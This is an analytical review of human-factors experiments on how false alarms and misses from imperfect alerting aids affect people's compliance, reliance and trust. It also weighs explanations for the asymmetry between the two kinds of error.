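Students went along with 35% of the aid's false alarms but only 5% of its misses. Dixon and colleagues concluded that students with the miss-prone aid watched the gauge more closely than students with the false-alarm-prone aid checked their alerts. But the two percentages aren't quite comparable. A failure the aid missed stayed on the gauge for at least 18 seconds, so students had plenty of time to notice it, whereas students who heard an alert were trying to respond quickly.

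The average student's errors can be estimated from the reported agreement rates. With the false-alarm-prone aid, the student was wrong on about 15 of 80 trials, accepting about 11 false alarms and rejecting only about 3 true ones. With the miss-prone aid, the student was wrong on about 9 trials, reporting a failure on about 7 when the gauge was in range and the aid was silent, and missing about 2 failures that the aid also missed.

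This is a mild form of the cry-wolf effect. Students still answered 93% of true alarms, but they took about four times as long as students with the perfect aid. Their accuracy was lower mainly because they believed false alarms. This is consistent with students checking the gauge after an alert and often misreading it.

The false-alarm group missed more failures and reported more failures that hadn't happened, so it did worse on the gauge task whichever error matters more. But it missed only about one more failure in every 40. If missed failures are far more serious than false reports, the main disadvantage of the false-alarm-prone aid was the delay of more than a second.

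### How far the comparison can be trusted

The evidence that false alarms did more harm than misses comes from the gauge task. Tracking error averaged 243 with the false-alarm-prone aid and 182 with the miss-prone aid, but this difference was not significant, so the experiment did not show that false alarms took more attention from the tracking task. It also didn't show that the two aids were equally harmful, because a rough calculation suggests that an experiment of this size would fail about two times in three to detect a true difference as large as the one observed.

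Each group started with eight students, but the researchers dropped one who had the miss-prone aid for exceptionally poor tracking. This must have lowered the miss-prone group's average tracking error, and one unusual student can change the average a lot in groups this small.

The group with the false-alarm-prone aid also heard nine times as many alerts as the group with the miss-prone aid (on 72 of the 80 trials, compared with 8). Counting tracking errors only before an alert removes the immediate distraction, but it can't rule out a lasting effect of so many interruptions.

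Real failures also happened about once a minute. This probably helped students with the miss-prone aid, who had good reason to watch the gauge and got constant practice at spotting failures. An operator whose equipment fails once a year would be much less likely to catch a failure that the alarm missed. The high base rate also raised the PPV to 56%, far higher than most alarms for rare hazards achieve.

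Both faulty aids were also much worse at detecting failures than the students they were supposed to help. Half of all trials contained a failure, so an alert from the false-alarm-prone aid raised the probability of one only from 50% to 56%. Silence throughout a trial from the miss-prone aid lowered it only from 50% to 44%. Each aid thus gave students very little information on 72 of the 80 trials. Each had a d′ of about 1.4, using the correction that Dixon and colleagues applied to students' perfect scores, which counts zero errors as half an error. Students working alone reached 3.03.

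### When a faulty aid is worse than none

Wickens and Dixon tried to estimate how accurate an aid must be to help at all. In a 2007 review of earlier experiments, they collected 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. They scored each comparison 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it and 0 if there was no significant difference, with 2 or −2 for a few more extreme cases. They fitted a straight line relating these scores to the proportion of trials on which the aid was right. The line crossed zero at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

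By this estimate, the two faulty aids in the 2007 experiment, both 60% reliable, were more likely to hurt than help. The experiment may therefore show which of two bad aids is worse, but not whether a designer should prefer false alarms or misses in a good one.

The 70% figure is less certain than it looks. In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) repeated the analysis for the Federal Aviation Administration, which was considering whether to show air traffic controllers more of the predictions from its conflict-detection software. They used 34 comparisons from 12 studies and measured the size of each effect, not just whether it was significant. Their line crossed zero at 65%, close to the original estimate, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%.

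All the comparisons in which people did worse with an aid came from two studies, the drone experiment by Dixon and Wickens and the 2007 experiment. The other ten studies showed no harm, so Rein and colleagues could not have estimated a crossing point from them alone. Explaining the 2007 results by the 70% rule is therefore partly circular, because that experiment supplied some of the evidence for the rule.

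A rule based on proportion correct is also hard to apply outside the laboratory, where someone has to decide which correct non-alerts to count. The conflict-detection software that Rein and colleagues assessed was above the 65% threshold if they counted every pair of aircraft it had correctly not flagged, and below it if they counted none. Even so, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, still cite a threshold of 70–75%. Compared with having no aid, students in their first experiment sorted shapes into two categories more slowly with an aid that was right 50% of the time, and no faster with one that was right 82% of the time. These aids recommended an answer on every trial, so the experiment can't separate the effects of false alarms from those of misses.

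Rein and colleagues also tested whether an aid's false alarm rate was related to its effect on performance. Aids with more false alarms seemed to do worse, but the trend was just short of significance and depended on four extreme results, some of them from the 2007 experiment. Without them, the trend reversed, again just short of significance. PPV was not reliably related to performance either.

Another experiment published in 2007 suggested the opposite. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots do a tracking task while an imperfect aid warned them of air traffic conflicts. The pilots were more accurate, and did better on the tracking task, when the aid gave four false alarms for every miss than when it gave equal numbers of each.

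## Why would false alarms make people distrust silence, and does the finding hold?

In the 2007 experiment, false alarms seem to have weakened both compliance and reliance, while misses weakened only reliance. Researchers have offered several explanations for this asymmetry, and these can be tested against later experiments.

### What might cause the asymmetry

False alarms may be easier to notice than misses, because a miss produces no alert and the operator may never spot the problem. An operator who notices most of the false alarms but few of the misses will think worse of a false-alarm-prone aid than of a miss-prone one, even if both are wrong equally often. If this explanation is right, the difference should disappear once both errors are equally easy to notice.

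Frequent alerts may also disrupt other work without making anyone distrust the aid's silence. If this disruption is the cause, the damage should grow with the number of alerts, and the asymmetry should disappear when people have only one task.

Another possibility is that people form a single opinion of the aid, and any error lowers it. A false alarm would then weaken reliance as well as compliance. A miss would do the same, so general distrust can't produce an asymmetry between the two unless something else gives false alarms more weight.

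People may also fear failing to act more than acting needlessly, because trusting a silence can mean missing a real danger, while answering a false alarm usually wastes only time. A cautious operator would keep answering alerts from a doubtful aid but soon stop trusting its silences, particularly when the stakes are high. This explains why reliance on silence would be fragile, but not why false alarms would damage it. They would do so only if the operator also took them as a sign that silence is unsafe.

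That inference is sometimes reasonable. An aid may raise many false alarms because its threshold is low, which makes its silence especially safe to trust, or because its sensor is poor, in which case it probably misses things too. An operator who sees only the false alarms can't easily tell which. The students in 2007 could, because they knew which kind of error their aid made.

### One opinion of the aid, or several?

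In *Examining single- and multiple-process theories of trust in automation* (2009), Rice had people search aerial photographs for weapons with an aid that was right on 55% to 100% of trials. False alarms reduced compliance a lot and reliance a little, while misses reduced reliance a lot and compliance a little. Unlike in the 2007 study, both kinds of error affected both responses.

A single opinion of the aid can't produce this pattern. If false alarms lowered that opinion more than misses did, they should have done more damage to both responses, but they did more damage only to compliance. Rice and Hunt (2009), in *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation*, compared four models using a similar search for enemy targets and concluded that only a model with several processes explained how people behaved. General distrust may still be one of those processes, since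 it would account for the smaller effects.

### Making misses as visible as false alarms

Two experiments published in 2011 tested whether false alarms do more harm than misses because they are easier to notice. People screened simulated X-ray images of baggage with an aid that displayed its judgments as text, so its misses and false alarms looked alike. False alarms still did more harm. The difference shrank when the aid did not present its false alarms as explicit messages, which suggests that people judge an aid more harshly for a wrong message than for a missing one, even when they can see both errors.

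This result has not replicated well. Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, repeated the baggage task and used points to bias people towards reporting targets, against reporting them, or neither way. They wanted to test whether people agree more with an aid that shares their bias, which might explain why some aids seem worse than others. They found no such tendency, and no general difference between the effects of false alarms and misses on accuracy or response time. People did respond faster to images that contained a target when they had the miss-prone aid, but ordinary compliance would explain that, because a miss-prone aid is more often right when it reports a target.

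Another experiment addressed a different weakness of the 2007 study, in which each faulty aid made either false alarms or misses, but never both. That may have made the errors unusually obvious, and real alarm systems make both kinds. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler gave 60 students aids that made both. On each trial, students looked at a blurred grid of nine digits for two seconds and decided whether it contained a 3, as half the grids did. A correct answer gained 10 points and a wrong one lost 10. When cues were given, they appeared two seconds before the grid, red to signal a 3 and green to signal none. After each answer, the screen showed whether it was right. Students did two blocks of 40 trials without cues, each followed by 100 trials with them.

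The researchers estimated each student's own threshold for reporting a target. They measured compliance as how far that threshold dropped after a red cue, compared with trials without cues, and reliance as how far it rose after a green one. Two groups had aids with the same NPV but different PPVs, which tested the effect of PPV on reliance. The other two groups had aids with the same PPV but different NPVs, which tested the effect of NPV on compliance. The error counts below follow from the predictive values and the 50% base rate.

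| PPV | NPV | Aid correct | False alarms per 100 trials | Misses per 100 trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 92% | 2 | 5 | Clear reliance |
| 75% | 90% | 81% | 15 | 4 | No detectable reliance |
| 90% | 95% | 92% | 5 | 2 | Clear compliance |
| 90% | 75% | 81% | 4 | 15 | Clear compliance |

For both groups in the top two rows, a green cue cut the chance of a target from 50% to 10%. Students with the higher PPV used that information, but those with the lower PPV set their thresholds much as they had without a cue. In the bottom two rows, lowering NPV had no detectable effect on compliance.

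The simple version of the noticeability explanation can't explain this, because a coloured cue appeared on every trial and feedback revealed the aid's misses as readily as its false alarms. Wiczorek and colleagues allow that people may still pay closer attention to a red cue than a green one, and so remember its errors better. That version is harder to refute because it doesn't depend on what people are able to see. Interruption is also an unlikely cause, since students had no second task and got a cue on every trial whichever aid they had.

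The aid's overall accuracy doesn't explain the result either. It fell from 92% to 81% in both comparisons, so if students had responded to accuracy alone, they would have complied less with the low-NPV aid, just as they relied less on the low-PPV one. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people who trust a green cue are considering how likely the system is to detect a real problem. But students relied less on the aid that detected slightly more of the targets, about 92% compared with 89%.

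The effect on reliance may be smaller than it appears from the thresholds. In a fuller analysis published in 2014, the researchers also compared how quickly students gave correct answers with and without cues. With green cues, correct answers were 0.94 seconds faster in the high-PPV group and 0.42 seconds faster in the low-PPV group. By that measure, a lower PPV roughly halved reliance.

The finding that NPV had no effect on compliance is also weak, because each group had only 15 students. If NPV had affected compliance half as strongly as PPV affected reliance, a rough calculation suggests that the experiment would have failed to detect it about two-thirds of the time. The researchers also did not test whether one effect was larger than the other. The experiment is good evidence that false alarms can weaken reliance, but much weaker evidence that misses do not affect compliance.

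Students in every group also gave the cues too little weight. The two better aids had a d′ of 3.03 on their own, but students using them reached only 2.39 in the final block. With the two worse aids, students reached 1.46, when they could have reached 1.93 by copying every cue.

### Fear of missing something

Fear of misses fits these results better. The points system penalised misses and false alarms equally, but so did the one in the chemical-plant experiments, and students there still took more trouble to avoid misses than false alarms.

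Wiczorek and Meyer tested this by giving 72 students the same task, searching an image for a 3, but describing it in two ways. They told half the students that they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, and the other half that they were sorting tissue into two types with a decision aid. When the aid was prone to false alarms, the cancer-screening group often paid for a second look at the image after both "target" and "no target" cues, while the tissue-sorting group did so much less often. When the aid was prone to misses, students mostly looked again after "no target" cues, and the description made little difference.

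This looks like the 2007 asymmetry, appearing only when a mistake seems dangerous. Wiczorek and Meyer think the result supports fear of misses as the explanation, though they don't consider the question settled. Each combination of aid and story had only 12 students, and that explanation does not predict that risk would matter for one aid and not the others.

Students also looked again more often after "no target" cues when the aid's PPV and NPV were both 80%, even in the tissue-sorting group, where neither answer was supposed to be dangerous. The task itself may explain this. Seeing a 3 settles the question, but a student who doesn't see one may have overlooked it. That would make a second look more useful after a "no target" cue, whether or not the student is afraid.

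Wiczorek and colleagues also cite a 2010 experiment by Gérard and Manzey as a sign that reliance is fragile. Compliance fell by about 25% when PPV dropped from 0.9 to 0.7, and reliance fell by about as much when NPV dropped only from 0.98 to 0.93. But the chance of error rose by a similar factor in both cases, from 10% to 30% after an alarm and from 2% to 7% during silence. People who judge changes in risk proportionally would respond about equally to both.

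### When false alarms help the other task

The pilots tested by Wickens and Colcombe did better at their other work when an alert raised more false alarms, although they should have done worse if false alarms weaken reliance. In each of two experiments, 12 pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on target while a new aircraft appeared on a traffic display every ten seconds. An alert warned them of aircraft that would come within three miles. In each 80-aircraft session, the alert made ten false alarms and ten misses in the first experiment, and 16 false alarms and four misses in the second.

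Average tracking error was 274 in the first experiment and 245 in the second. Pilots also separated conflicts from safe passes far better in the second (d′ of 3.38, compared with 1.89), although the two alert systems were about equally sensitive. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain such a large improvement. They suggest that the pilots took longer to respond, which gave each conflict more time to become obvious.

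False alarms reduced compliance only in some conditions. Pilots who got more false alarms responded about a second later when the tracking task was easy to control, or when the alert had an extra "maybe" level. With an ordinary two-level alert, their response times suggested that they complied more and relied more.

The lower threshold had reduced PPV only slightly, from about 78% to 70%, while raising NPV from about 71% to over 80%. Pilots therefore had good reason to rely more on silence and little reason to ignore alerts. Wickens and Colcombe warned that the benefit might not last at much lower thresholds, where most alerts would be false. Their comparison also used different pilots in two separate experiments, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison of randomly assigned groups.

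In the second experiment, which had more alerts, pilots tracked slightly worse when the alert was a voice than when it was a light, although the difference was only marginally significant. In the first experiment, the type of alert made no difference to tracking. Frequent spoken alerts may therefore take attention from other work even when people trust them, which would help explain why the effects of false alarms on a second task vary so much between experiments.

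### Is trust the cause?

Most of these explanations assume that errors change how much people trust an aid, and that trust then changes what they do. Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2017), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, measured both steps. Their 88 participants did a simulated flight task while responding to a signalling system that was right 90% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other. The system's errors were mostly false alarms for some participants and mostly misses for others. Half the participants were in a high-risk group and half in a low-risk one.

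False alarms affected compliance but not reliance, and misses did the reverse. This matches the independence that Meyer's work had implied and contradicts the 2007 result. The sample was larger than in the 2007 study, and the aid was equally unreliable in its worse condition.

Chancey and colleagues then used mediation analysis, which tests whether error rates predict trust and whether trust predicts behaviour after controlling for error rates. Trust helped explain why false alarms reduced compliance, but the evidence suggested that it did not explain why misses reduced reliance. After misses, people may watch the raw data more closely because they have learned they need to, whatever they think of the system.

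The results were different for particular aspects of trust. In the high-risk group, false alarms had no overall effect on reliance, but they were linked to lower reliance through people's trust in the way the system worked. Chancey's *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), the doctoral dissertation on the same experiment, traces these links back to people's trust in the system's performance. General distrust would create this kind of path, which appeared only when people had something to lose. But the researchers measured trust and did not manipulate it, so something else that changed along with trust could have been responsible.

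Trust ratings are also a fairly poor guide to behaviour. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had 72 students steer a simulated ship away from collisions with advice that was right 87.5% of the time when a turn was needed. Students who said they trusted the advice more also tended to follow it more, but the correlation was only 0.45, so differences in trust accounted for about 20% of the variation in compliance (0.45²). In a second experiment with 56 students, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.67 in the two groups, or about 35% and 45% of the variation. Pharmer and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens that found no significant correlation between individuals' trust and their dependence on automation.

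A weak correlation doesn't rule out trust as a cause. Students rated their trust only once, at the end, on a ten-point scale, and a rough measure makes any relationship look weaker than it is. They may also have based their ratings partly on how often they remembered following the advice, which would make the relationship look stronger. Because the aid gave advice on every trial, the experiment could not distinguish compliance with alarms from reliance on silence.

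People can also rate a system lower for misses than for false alarms, the opposite order from the 2007 experiment. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, showed people short image sequences from railway tracks, with red highlights on everyone an AI system had supposedly detected. Müller had placed the highlights by hand, so she controlled the errors. In one experiment, 33 people without railway expertise rated the system from 0 to 100. Their average rating was 95 when it made no errors, 79 when it highlighted an object as a person, and 65 when it missed someone.

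The danger to the missed person affected ratings most. Ratings averaged 38 when the system missed someone close to the train and in its path, and 80 when it missed someone far away and outside the path. For people and objects outside the path, participants rated misses lower than false alarms only when the person or object was close to the train. Müller had told participants that the system could not judge danger and that its only job was to detect people, but they still marked it down for the possible consequences.

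This supports the idea that people fear misses more than false alarms when a miss could kill someone, but it doesn't show that false alarms make them distrust silence. Müller's participants could see every error and had nothing to operate, so they never had to decide whether to keep watching the track while the system was silent. Someone who rates a miss as far worse than a false alarm might still stop watching once they had other work to do.
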